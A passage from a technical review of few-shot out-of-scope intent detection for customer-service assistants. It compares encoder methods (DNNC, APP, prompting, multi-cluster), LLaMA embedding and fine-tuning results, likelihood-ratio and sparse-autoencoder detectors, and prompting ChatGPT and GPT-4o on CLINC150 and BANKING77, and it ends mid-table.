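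Most of DNNC's gain comes from handling valid messages better. OOD recall rose by only 1.4 points, and the OOD messages were easy to detect, since hardly any of CLINC150's own OOD messages are about banking. In one of the paper's near-OOD examples, a customer asks how long it would take to pay off a card by paying an extra $50 a month, which the assistant doesn't support. Even though it reads both messages together, DNNC matched this to a question about how long the customer has left to pay a credit card bill, with a score of 0.945. A valid request to transfer ten dollars, which DNNC classified correctly, scored 0.934, so any threshold that rejects the first message also rejects the second. By contrast, a question about American football scored 0.006.

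More training examples can reduce OOD recall. With all 150 intents known, increasing the number of examples per intent from five to ten raised DNNC's in-scope accuracy from 84.9% to 91.6% but lowered its OOD recall from 90.1% to 83.0%. The model became more confident in general. The softmax classifier's OOD recall rose slightly with the same increase in examples.

The 2020 paper also sets the threshold on the dataset's ordinary development set, which includes 100 OOD messages and 20 messages per known intent. A developer with only five examples per intent would not have data like this. DNNC is also slow because it runs the encoder once per labelled example. At 5 shots, one message took 73 milliseconds with 15 intents and 697 milliseconds with 150. For 15 intents, using a quick embedding search to pass only the 20 closest examples to DNNC cut the time to 36 milliseconds with practically the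 same accuracy.

AIDOIL also uses matching, but it compares a message with a learned representation of each intent instead of with individual examples. *Towards Trustworthy Dialogue Systems with Advanced Out-of-Scope Intent Detection Model* (2025) reports that AIDOIL improved OOD detection accuracy by an average of 7.21% on three datasets, without added OOD training data.

### Learning from unlabelled messages

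A bank that has labelled only a few messages may still have thousands of unlabelled ones in its logs, including some requests that its assistant doesn't support. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *APP*, use unlabelled messages like these in two stages.

In the first stage, BERT trains on the labelled examples alone. Each intent gets a *prototype*, a vector that training moves towards the centre of the intent's examples. Training also pulls together messages with the same intent and pushes apart messages with different intents. The confidence score for a new message is its highest cosine similarity to any prototype.

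In the second stage, the model scores the unlabelled messages and labels the extreme cases itself, a technique known as *pseudo-labelling*. The cut-offs are the fifth-highest and fifth-lowest scores. The model labels messages above the upper cut-off as examples of the known intent they match and those below the lower one as OOD, and leaves out the messages in between. Training then moves the first group closer to the prototypes and the second group further away. The process repeats for 50 rounds, and more messages get correct labels as the two groups separate.

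(The printed formulas don't quite describe this. They compare a cosine with margins of 1.1 and 2.8, and a cosine never exceeds 1, so the term that pushes OOD messages away would have no effect. In the experiments it does have one, so the code presumably uses a similarity with a wider range.)

The main test has 19 known banking intents and 58 unknown ones:

| Method | 5-shot in-scope accuracy | 5-shot OOD recall | 10-shot in-scope accuracy | 10-shot OOD recall |
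|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 53.5% | 56.4% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Energy | 53.6% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 68.8% |
| Prototypes only | 61.0% | 73.3% | 66.9% | 78.0% |
| Prototypes and pseudo-labels (APP) | 64.0% | 76.0% | 71.6% | 87.0% |

This is better evidence of improved near-OOD detection than the results for DNNC or the synthetic embeddings. The unknown messages are all banking requests, and recall rises together with in-scope accuracy, so the system isn't just rejecting more messages. At 5 shots, the prototypes account for most of the gain. The unlabelled messages help more at 10 shots, probably because a better first-stage model labels them more accurately.

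Even so, the 5-shot system gets 73.1% of all test messages right, less than the 75.3% it would get by refusing every message. With ten examples per class, APP reaches 83.2%.

Pseudo-labelling can also lower OOD recall. When Wang and colleagues used only the pseudo-labels for known intents, recall at 5 shots fell from 73.3% to 62.6%. The first-stage model had been trained without OOD messages, and without a term that pushes such messages away from the known intents, many of them ended up among those intents.

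The set-up gives APP an important advantage. In the 10-shot test, 6,721 of the 8,813 unlabelled messages (76%) come from the same 58 unknown intents as the test messages, so APP trains on unlabelled examples of the requests it will have to reject. That is realistic for unsupported requests that customers make often, but not for new ones. The lowest-scoring messages in such a pool are also very likely to be OOD, which they might not be if only 5% of the logs were OOD. When three quarters of the intents were known, and the pool therefore had far fewer unknown messages, pseudo-labels raised OOD recall at 10 shots only from 62.5% to 65.7%.

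Setting the threshold also requires extra labels. Wang and colleagues set it so that 75% of known validation messages pass, and the validation set in the 10-shot test is as large as the labelled training set. Because this threshold rejects about a quarter of known messages, it also limits in-scope accuracy to roughly 75%. This may be why APP's in-scope accuracy is 71.6% with ten examples and still 71.5% with twenty.

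### Prompting an encoder

Fine-tuning normally adds a new, randomly initialised classification layer to the encoder, and five examples per intent are not much to train it with. *Prompt-based learning* avoids this by recasting classification as the task the encoder was pre-trained on. BERT, for example, was pre-trained to fill in missing words, so a developer can place a message in a template such as "The customer wants to ___" and classify it by the words the model predicts for the blank. Training then builds on what the encoder learned in pre-training, though unlike prompting an LLM, it usually still changes the model's weights.

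Jiang, De Raedt and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot out-of-scope intent classification*, built an OOD detector this way and added a short description of each intent. The descriptions are the only extra data, and a developer can write them in minutes. The detector beat three strong baselines at every training set size they tried, and different wordings of the descriptions made little difference. With one or five examples per intent, a natural-language template worked better than an artificially structured one, which fits the idea that the encoder is drawing on its pre-training.

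Jiang and colleagues compare the methods by a new metric, AU-IOC, the area under a curve that combines in-scope accuracy with OOD recall. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on one particular threshold, but unlike AUROC, it also falls when a system confuses one known intent with another. That makes it a sensible overall score for an assistant. But a method can raise it just by classifying valid messages better, so prompting's higher AU-IOC doesn't establish that prompting improves near-OOD detection.

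### Several clusters per intent

Xu and colleagues' multi-cluster method (July 2026) changes the shape of the boundary but not the encoder. ADB draws one boundary around each intent. If customers express an intent in two quite different ways, its centre falls in a gap between two groups of messages. A single boundary wide enough for both groups also encloses the gap, where unknown requests may lie.

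The difference can be large. Suppose the two groups fill two balls of equal size that just touch. In two dimensions, the smallest circle around both has twice their combined area. In ten dimensions, the smallest enclosing ball has 512 times their combined volume.

With two clusters per intent, the gap can stay outside the boundary. The embeddings come from MiniLM, a frozen encoder with 22 million parameters, and the radius of each cluster is

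$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's messages to its centre. The distance scales each dimension by its variance within that cluster. Two further stages, based on a small language model with 135 million parameters, choose the intent for accepted messages.

On BANKING77, the method detected unknown requests better than ADB but classified known ones worse in two of the three tests:

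| Intents known | OOD F1, ADB | OOD F1, multi-cluster | Known F1, ADB | Known F1, multi-cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.851 | 0.940 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
| Half | 0.794 | 0.882 | 0.814 | 0.749 |
| Three quarters | 0.673 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.703 |

This is the reverse of the pattern for synthetic embeddings and DNNC. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker known-intent results to the later stages, and the figures support this. With three quarters of the intents known, the system can reach an OOD F1 of 0.865 only if it rejects at most about 10% of valid messages, so most of its errors on valid messages must come from choosing the wrong intent. A developer could replace the later stages with a better classifier.

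The clusters themselves may contribute less to these results than they seem to. When Xu and colleagues removed the multi-cluster first stage and used the next stage to reject messages, OOD F1 was still 0.913, 0.829 and 0.842, so the first stage added only 2 to 5 points. They didn't compare two clusters per intent with one. They also used OOD validation messages to choose $\lambda$, which makes it easier to place the boundary well.

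Unlike ordinary RoBERTa, the version of MiniLM used here had already been trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. This may explain why it gives strong results when frozen, while frozen RoBERTa failed on held-out news categories.

None of these tests is few-shot. Xu and colleagues trained on 60% of the data, which is about 100 messages per banking intent, or 50 per cluster. With five examples per intent, a cluster would have two or three. By chance, these examples would have nearly the same values in some of the 384 dimensions, so the estimated variances there would be close to zero. Nearly all valid messages would then fall far outside the radius unless the developer applied something like shrinkage.

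## Controlled tests: the internal representations of large language models

Most of the systems in the previous section rely on encoders with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Large language models (LLMs) have many times more and are trained on far more text, so their embeddings might already separate requests that an encoder confuses. The detector passes the customer's message through the LLM once, without generating an answer, then takes an embedding from one of the model's layers and scores it. This requires access to the model's weights, which rules out models that companies offer only through an online service.

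### Frozen LLaMA

Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested this with LLaMA, a family of openly available LLMs from 2023 with 7 to 65 billion parameters (7B to 65B). They treated about half of CLINC150's 15 banking intents as known and the rest as unknown, then did the same with the travel domain. Both tests are near-OOD because the known and unknown intents come from the same domain.

Each message goes into a short template that ends with a marker for where the answer should start, and the last token supplies the embedding. LLaMA processes text from left to right, so only the last token's embedding can reflect the whole message. The cosine score compares this embedding with those of about 150 stored messages, 20 for each known intent.

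| Frozen model | Cosine AUROC, banking | Cosine FAR@95, banking | Mahalanobis FAR@95, banking | Softmax FAR@95, banking | Cosine FAR@95, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.891 | 0.587 | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.738 |
| 13B | 0.903 | 0.514 | 0.408 | 0.769 | 0.730 |
| 30B | 0.910 | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.813 | 0.523 |
| 65B | 0.956 | 0.200 | 0.255 | 0.604 | 0.076 |

At the 95% threshold, the 7B model accepts 59% of unknown banking requests and the 65B model accepts 20%. Much of the improvement comes in the last step, from 30B to 65B. The 65B model needed four 80-gigabyte GPUs, while the 7B model needed one.

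The softmax and energy scores do badly because they use the probability of the first token of each intent's name. A frozen model has not been given the list of intents, so it is unlikely to produce any of those names. In one far-OOD test, with film reviews as the known data, the 7B model's energy score had an AUROC of 0.368, which is worse than guessing.

For far-OOD inputs, both distance scores reach an AUROC of at least 0.99 with every size of LLaMA, but an LLM isn't always necessary. With 20 Newsgroups as the known data, frozen RoBERTa-large and frozen LLaMA-7B both score 0.998 using cosine similarity. With film reviews as the known data, LLaMA scores 0.990 and RoBERTa 0.919. Compressing LLaMA's weights to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, lowers its score on film reviews to 0.960.

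### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model to generate the name of the right intent. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These are the results on the banking intents:

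| Shots | Accuracy on known intents | Cosine AUROC | Cosine FAR@95 | Mahalanobis FAR@95 | Energy FAR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 0.905 | 0.510 | 1.000 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 88.2% | 0.962 | 0.255 | 0.614 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 94.9% | 0.968 | 0.157 | 0.424 | 0.346 |
| Full data | 97.3% | 0.964 | 0.147 | 0.231 | 0.225 |

With ten examples per intent, the fine-tuned 7B model accepts fewer unknown requests than the frozen 65B model. Adding more examples hardly helps. The test has only 210 to 240 unknown requests, so the difference between a FAR@95 of 0.157 and 0.147 is about two requests. On the travel intents, FAR@95 falls from 0.481 with one example per intent to 0.148, 0.078 and 0.049 as examples are added.

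Each set-up needs twice as many labelled messages as its shot number, because it also has a validation set the same size as the training set. The detector uses the validation messages as its stored examples, so a "5-shot" system needs ten labelled messages per intent.

With one stored message per intent, the Mahalanobis distance does no better than chance. With five messages, it still accepts 61% of unknown requests, while cosine similarity accepts 26%. The energy score does much better than the 0.818 it reached on the frozen model, because the fine-tuned model has learned to produce the intent names.

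### Comparison with RoBERTa

For the banking intents, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about a twentieth as many parameters, on the full training data. All values are AUROCs:

| Score | RoBERTa-large | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.821 | 0.958 |
| Cosine | 0.793 | 0.964 |
| Energy | 0.717 | 0.930 |
| Softmax | 0.670 | 0.936 |

RoBERTa tended to confuse requests with similar meanings. When account balance was a known intent and bill balance was not, it assigned most messages like "what are my bills this month" to account balance. LLaMA usually got these right, but it also failed on "what is the balance on my bills".

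This is the most direct evidence that LLM embeddings detect near-OOD requests better than encoder embeddings, and the gap is wide. But it comes from one domain with full training data. Liu and colleagues report no near-OOD results for RoBERTa with one, five or ten examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much an LLM helps when examples are scarce.

RoBERTa's scores also look too low. Liu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.670 from the softmax score with the full training data. In the 2022 study by Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, which used the same score, RoBERTa fine-tuned on just five examples per intent refused 15% of valid CLINC150 banking messages and missed 21.6% of near-OOD ones. Those error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.90 under the normal model used earlier, and it should be at least 0.81 for any reasonably behaved score. The two studies held out different intents, which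 may account for some of the difference, but Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues deliberately chose held-out intents that resemble the known ones. A better-trained RoBERTa would probably narrow LLaMA's lead.

### Do encoder embeddings fail because they sit in a narrow cone?

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to *anisotropy*. Embeddings are isotropic if they point in all directions about equally, and anisotropic if they crowd into a narrow cone. The measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of $n$ sentences with embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

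$$\text{anisotropy} = \left|\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \lt j}\cos(z_i,z_j)\right|$$

On the CLINC150 banking messages, the value is 0.999 for RoBERTa-large (an angle of about 2 degrees) and 0.55 for LLaMA-7B (about 57 degrees). Liu and colleagues conclude that LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic and that this is why cosine similarity works so well on them. But isotropic embeddings would have a value near zero, so LLaMA's are still anisotropic, though much less so than RoBERTa's.

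The explanation sounds plausible, but a high average cosine doesn't have to hurt a detector. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a long vector $c$, the same for all messages, and a short vector $u_i$ at right angles to it that carries the meaning. Then

$$\cos(z_i,z_j) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2}{2\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

All the cosines are close to 1, but they still rank pairs of messages by how much the meaningful parts differ, and a detector needs only that ranking. If known messages score 0.9995 and unknown ones 0.9990, a threshold between those values separates them perfectly. Frozen RoBERTa's 0.998 on 20 Newsgroups shows that cosine similarity can work on its embeddings.

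The Mahalanobis distance also tests whether the cone is the main problem. It subtracts the class mean, which removes $c$, and divides by the variance in each direction, which corrects for unequal spread. If the cone were the main problem, this score should bring RoBERTa close to LLaMA, but it raises RoBERTa's AUROC only from 0.793 to 0.821, while LLaMA has 0.958 with the same score. The correction is incomplete, because about 150 stored messages are too few to determine the variance in all 1,024 of RoBERTa-large's dimensions. Still, Uppaal and colleagues found that frozen RoBERTa did far worse on held-out news categories with the Mahalanobis distance than with nearest neighbours.

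The anisotropy values also appear to describe the models before fine-tuning, but the comparison they are meant to explain used a fine-tuned RoBERTa. If fine-tuning spreads banking intents as far apart as it spread Uppaal and colleagues' news categories, the fine-tuned model's embeddings no longer lie in a narrow cone.

Earlier work also casts doubt on whether the embeddings form a cone. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) suggests that a few dimensions with extreme values cause most of the anisotropy in BERT and RoBERTa. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that removing five dimensions from word embeddings reduced the anisotropy to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model tested, including RoBERTa. A review, *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), describes evidence that the embeddings drift in one shared direction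 and only look like a cone when projected into fewer dimensions. That evidence covers BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which generates text from left to right as LLaMA does, so the problem isn't specific to encoders.

LLaMA's size and much larger training set are simpler possible explanations, since they may let it represent more of the differences between similar requests. A quick experiment could test the anisotropy explanation directly by subtracting the mean from RoBERTa's embeddings, rescaling each dimension and recomputing the cosine scores.

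### Newer models, and a conflicting result

Results for newer frozen models make it harder to rely on cosine similarity. Li, Wang and colleagues compared several scores on the final layer of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, as baselines for SCOPE. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, Llama 2 did slightly better than LLaMA, so one would expect similar or better values. These are the AUROCs of the two frozen 7B models on CLINC150's banking intents:

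| Score | LLaMA, Liu and colleagues | Llama 2, Li, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.891 | 0.534 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.799 |
| Softmax | 0.720 | 0.890 |
| Energy | 0.722 | 0.887 |

The order reverses, with cosine similarity now close to chance. Differences in set-up could explain this. Liu and colleagues' template makes the last token the same for every message. Without a template, the last token comes from the customer's message, often a question mark or the word "card", and its embedding will partly reflect that token. The two groups may also have used different reference points for cosine similarity. Li, Wang and colleagues describe their cosine score as using precomputed statistics, which could mean a single average of the known messages. Several distinct intents would lie at very different angles from such an average. Either way, a developer can't assume that cosine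 similarity on a frozen LLM will reach 0.89.

SCOPE's BANKING77 split is harder still. The best of the same four scores was the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.671. The softmax score had 0.468. (The printed values for cosine and energy match to four decimal places on both metrics, which looks like a copying error.)

Li, Wang and colleagues also tried SCOPE's linear classifier on frozen models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Falcon families. This classifier trains on OOD examples and can use any layer, so the results aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues'. The BANKING77 split remained much harder than far-OOD inputs or a change of domain. Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC generally rose with model size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. This agrees with the LLaMA results and the Qwen3 results on CLINC150's own out-of-scope messages.

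### Generating a name or choosing a class

LLaMA's advantage may also depend on how developers fine-tune it. *Discriminative* fine-tuning, the usual method for encoders, replaces the model's output layer with a new one that has one output per intent. *Generative* fine-tuning keeps the original output layer and trains the model to write the intent's name. If the name $a$ consists of $L$ tokens, training maximises

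$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The generative method has the model predict the next token, as it did in pre-training. It can also use the model's existing associations with words such as "transfer" or "balance". A discriminative output layer starts with random weights and treats the intents as arbitrary categories.

Liu and colleagues first compared the two on film reviews with full training data and far-OOD inputs. All four scores did better after generative fine-tuning, and they held up better as training continued. The near-OOD comparison comes from Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, who used LLaMA-7B and cosine similarity throughout. Their table also includes a third method, prototype matching:

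| Shots | Fine-tuning method | Banking accuracy | Banking FAR@95 | Travel accuracy | Travel FAR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Generative | 88.2% | 0.255 | 96.4% | 0.148 |
| 5 | Discriminative | 91.9% | 0.390 | 98.1% | 0.176 |
| 5 | Prototype matching | 96.4% | 0.215 | 99.0% | 0.103 |
| 10 | Generative | 94.9% | 0.157 | 98.4% | 0.078 |
| 10 | Discriminative | 95.9% | 0.266 | 99.1% | 0.075 |
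| 10 | Prototype matching | 96.7% | 0.149 | 99.3% | 0.063 |
| Full | Generative | 97.3% | 0.147 | 99.1% | 0.049 |
| Full | Discriminative | 98.8% | 0.197 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Full | Prototype matching | 98.3% | 0.141 | 99.7% | 0.006 |

Generative fine-tuning is clearly better than discriminative fine-tuning at detecting unknown requests on banking. On travel, the two are about equal at ten shots, and discriminative fine-tuning is better with full data. So the claim that generative fine-tuning generalises better doesn't hold for every near-OOD test.

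Discriminative fine-tuning is also more accurate on known intents in all six comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, which counts a generated name as correct only if it matches the intent's name exactly. A discriminative model chooses from a fixed set of outputs, so it can't lose accuracy through misspelled names.

### Matching messages to prototypes

Prototype matching tries to combine the two advantages by using the meaning of the intent names without having to generate them. Each intent $i$ gets a prototype $p_i$, the embedding that the LLM $g$ computes for the intent's name preceded by $M$ trainable vectors:

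$$p_i = g\big([S]_1 [S]_2 \dots [S]_M\,[\text{name}_i]\big)$$

The trainable vectors start out as the embeddings of an ordinary phrase such as "banking intent of". Training then brings each message $x$ closer to the prototype of its own intent $j$ than to the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(g(x),p_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(g(x),p_i)/\tau)}$$

Liu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01, so small differences in cosine produce large differences in probability. With eight intents, if the right prototype's cosine is 0.1 higher than each of the others, the right intent gets a probability of 99.97%. The loss is then almost zero, and training does little to separate the intents further. Known intents can therefore stay close together, which makes an unknown request that falls between them hard to detect.

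A second loss addresses this by penalising similarity between the prototypes themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(p_i,p_j)^2$$

The diversity loss reaches zero when all prototypes are at right angles to each other. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diversity}}$. Training updates both the trainable vectors and the LLM, again through LoRA. The system uses the prototypes to choose which intent to output, but it still uses the highest cosine similarity to a stored validation message to decide whether to refuse.

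In the 5-shot banking test, adding the diversity loss to the matching loss reduced FAR@95 from 0.324 to 0.215 and raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.4%. Generative fine-tuning had a FAR@95 of 0.255, which was better than the matching loss alone but worse than the two losses together. The trainable vectors also help, since prototypes made from the bare intent names classified known messages less accurately in another comparison.

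As with several of the encoder methods, this method improves the sorting of valid messages more than the detection of out-of-distribution ones. At 5 shots, accuracy on banking rises by 8 points over generative fine-tuning, while the drop in FAR@95 from 0.255 to 0.215 amounts to eight to ten messages. At 10 shots, the difference in FAR@95 is about two messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only LLaMA-7B and only CLINC150. BANKING77 would be a harder test because it has more intents and some of them overlap. Prototypes at right angles could even hurt there, since they would force apart intents whose messages are similar.

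### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An LLM also assigns a probability to every text, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model fine-tuned on known messages should assign higher probabilities to similar messages than to others, but this likelihood is a poor score on its own. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) got an AUROC of 0.008 with 20 Newsgroups as known data and short film-review sentences as OOD data. In nearly every pair of one known and one OOD text, the OOD text had the higher likelihood, because the known texts were much longer and each additional token lowers the product.

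They correct for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning:

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

A long text or a rare word lowers both terms, so its effect largely cancels. The remainder reflects how much fine-tuning raised the probability of this particular text. In the same test, the AUROC rose from 0.008 to 1.000. The base model stands in for the unknown OOD distribution, as the overall Gaussian does in the relative Mahalanobis distance. This assumes that OOD inputs look like ordinary human language.

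The method needs no intent labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compared it with an older Mahalanobis detector that does use labels. These are the AUROCs on what they call near-OOD data, with Llama 2 7B as the LLM:

| Dataset | Likelihood alone | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

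Using Llama 2 13B or Mistral 7B made little difference. The ratio did well on the first two datasets but clearly worse than the label-based detector on CLINC150. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that labels carry more information when there are 150 intents than when there are 5 or 13.

None of this shows that the ratio would catch an unknown banking request. The SNIPS test treats weather and restaurant bookings as unknown, while the known intents concern music, books and films. CLINC150's own OOD messages are rarely close to any one intent. Fine-tuning on other card requests makes phrases like "I have a problem with my card" more probable, even in a message that goes on to report a stolen card. Only the last few words of that message would lower the score, and the shared words could outweigh them.

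Short messages are a problem even in far-OOD tests. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tried to detect general-knowledge questions using MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics. When applied to the questions alone, the ratio had AUROCs of 0.214 and 0.130 on two of three question sets. They then let the model answer each question and scored the answer as well. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them. Scoring the answer given the question raised the two AUROCs to 0.739 and 0.751. The same score did badly for a model fine-tuned on law, where scoring the answer by itself worked much better, so a developer would have to find out which version suits the model.

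The assumption that the text is ordinary language can also fail. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings. The base model also assigns low probability to these, so subtracting its log-likelihood cancels a useful signal. With no spam in the training data, plain likelihood detected spam with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.866 for the likelihood ratio.

All these tests used models fine-tuned on full datasets. With five examples per intent, the fine-tuned model might memorise their wording, which would raise the probability it assigns to those examples but not to valid requests phrased differently.

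### Following features from layer to layer

In May 2026, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* described a detector that leaves the LLM frozen and follows how its representation of a text changes from one layer to the next. It uses *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), separately trained networks that rewrite an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what a feature stands for, such as "references to financial data and reporting metrics". The method works as follows:

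1. At each layer, an SAE with about 16,000 features rewrites the embedding of every token.
2. The detector averages the features over the tokens, drops those that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest.
3. From known texts, it counts how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs together with feature $j$ in the next, and turns the counts into probabilities $p_\ell(j \mid i)$.
4. It scores a new text by the average of $-\log p_\ell(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of active features and all layers. A high value means that the transitions are unusual for known texts.

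In a preliminary comparison, using transitions instead of individual features raised the average AUROC from 0.845 to 0.916. The main experiments used Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with 2 or 9 billion parameters. They also repeated the likelihood ratio on the same models, which gives a check on that method with newer LLMs:

| Known and unknown data | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
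|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups and four other datasets | 0.917–0.985 | 0.954–0.988 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.995–0.999 |
| AG News, one category known | 0.88–0.98 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.73–0.79 |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The transitions separate far-OOD texts well, though less well than the likelihood ratio. On near-OOD data, they clearly beat the ratio on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, but fail on CLINC150 with the 2B model. The ratio does worse on CLINC150 than the 0.917 that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues got with Llama 2, so a newer base model does not guarantee a better result.

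Some of the detector's errors on AG News come from the labels. When business was the known category, the science and technology articles it accepted most readily were mainly about company earnings, such as one headed "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". When science and technology was the known category, it accepted business articles about new software. Many readers would also put these articles in the known category.

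The paper attributes the weak result on CLINC150 to a "representation resolution mismatch". The 150 intents are more fine-grained than the SAE's features, so many different requests activate overlapping sets of features and produce similar transitions. For example, a report of a stolen card and a request to link a card might both activate features for bank cards and for asking for help, with no feature for theft among the ten strongest. The 9B model's better result is consistent with this explanation if larger models have more fine-grained features.

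However, the same model did worse than the 2B model on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS, which that account doesn't predict. The breadth of CLINC150 may matter as much. The detector pools all the known intents without distinguishing between them, and because they span ten domains, many transitions become familiar, leaving fewer that could mark a message as unknown. Holding out intents within the banking domain would separate the two explanations, because the known messages would then be narrow in topic but still very similar to the unknown ones.

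## Controlled tests: asking a large language model to classify or reject

A developer without access to an LLM's embeddings can still describe the task, list the intents, and have the model answer with one of them or with "none of these". This works with any LLM and requires no training, but the answer usually comes without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust.

### What goes into the prompt

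Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, gave ChatGPT a prompt with four parts: a role ("out-of-domain intent detector") with instructions, the names of the supported intents, a fixed answer format, and the customer's message. ChatGPT had to return either a supported intent or the word "unknown". The zero-shot version included no example messages. The few-shot version added one, three or five after each intent's name, but no examples of unknown messages.

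Free-text answers can break the required format. In a test with all 150 CLINC150 intents, ChatGPT answered about 8.5% of messages with an intent that wasn't on the list. For example, it returned "math" when asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100. A person would understand that as a rejection, but a program that expects "unknown" can't use it.

Sali and Toraman's tool-calling set-up avoids this problem, because GPT-4o can only choose an intent's tool or "fallback". In the zero-shot version, each tool has only a name. In the few-shot version, its description also contains 10 or 45 example messages. The few-shot instructions also include nine worked examples, five of which end in "fallback". In one of these five, the assistant can cancel credit cards, but the customer wants to cancel an account. The few-shot prompt therefore includes a few near-OOD cases, though their intents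 are invented.

### ChatGPT and the number of intents

Wang and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on BANKING77 with half of the intents known. It rejected 22% of unknown requests and had an OOD F1 of 0.338. UniNL, a 2022 method that fine-tunes an encoder and scores requests by their nearest neighbours, rejected 78% and had an OOD F1 of 0.812. UniNL had the full training set, while GPT-3.5 had only the intents' names.

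They then varied the number of known banking intents from 5 to 40, always with 20 unknown intents:

| Known intents | ID accuracy, no examples | ID accuracy, 1 example | ID accuracy, 5 examples | OOD recall, no examples | OOD recall, 1 example | OOD recall, 5 examples | OOD recall, UniNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 90% | 90% | 73% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 90% | 52% | 77% | 80% | 89% |
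| 20 | 75% | 79% | 88% | 49% | 62% | 66% | 88% |
| 30 | 74% | 79% | 92% | 31% | 54% | 48% | 78% |
| 40 | 67% | 77% | 87% | 32% | 46% | 33% | 77% |

With five known intents and five examples of each, ChatGPT came close to UniNL in OOD recall and was well ahead in ID accuracy. With 40 known intents, it missed two thirds of the unknown requests. UniNL's recall also fell, but much less.

The effect of adding examples depends on the number of intents. The first example per intent raised OOD recall in every row. With 30 or 40 intents, going from one example to five raised ID accuracy by 10 to 13 points but lowered OOD recall by 7 to 13 points. At 40 intents, this drop cancelled nearly all the OOD recall gained from the first example.

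OOD F1 makes the effect of adding intents look somewhat larger than it was. With five examples, F1 fell from 0.93 at 5 intents to 0.47 at 40, but the share of OOD messages in the test also fell, from 80% to 33%. That change alone would have lowered F1 to about 0.85, even if ChatGPT had kept rejecting the same shares of valid and OOD messages.

In a zero-shot comparison of six LLMs, GPT-4 had a higher ID accuracy than ChatGPT (87.5% compared with 74.8%) but almost the same OOD recall (49.5% compared with 48.5%). In many of the errors Wang and colleagues show, the model chose an intent close in meaning to the customer's question. For example, when a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, an unknown intent in that test, ChatGPT assigned the question to the intent about charges for topping up by bank transfer.

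### GPT-4o with and without examples

Sali and Toraman also held out half of the intents in each dataset. Given only the intent names, GPT-4o refused 66.0% of unknown requests on BANKING77 and had an OOD F1 of 0.716, about twice ChatGPT's. In the table, "five nearest" means that an embedding search first picks the five intents most similar to the message, and GPT-4o then chooses only among those and "fallback". The shares of valid messages refused are approximate, calculated from the published recall and F1.

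| Prompt | BANKING77: ID F1 | BANKING77: OOD recall | BANKING77: valid refused | CLINC150: ID F1 | CLINC150: OOD recall | CLINC150: valid refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.772 | 66.0% | 18% | 0.885 | 82.9% | 13% |
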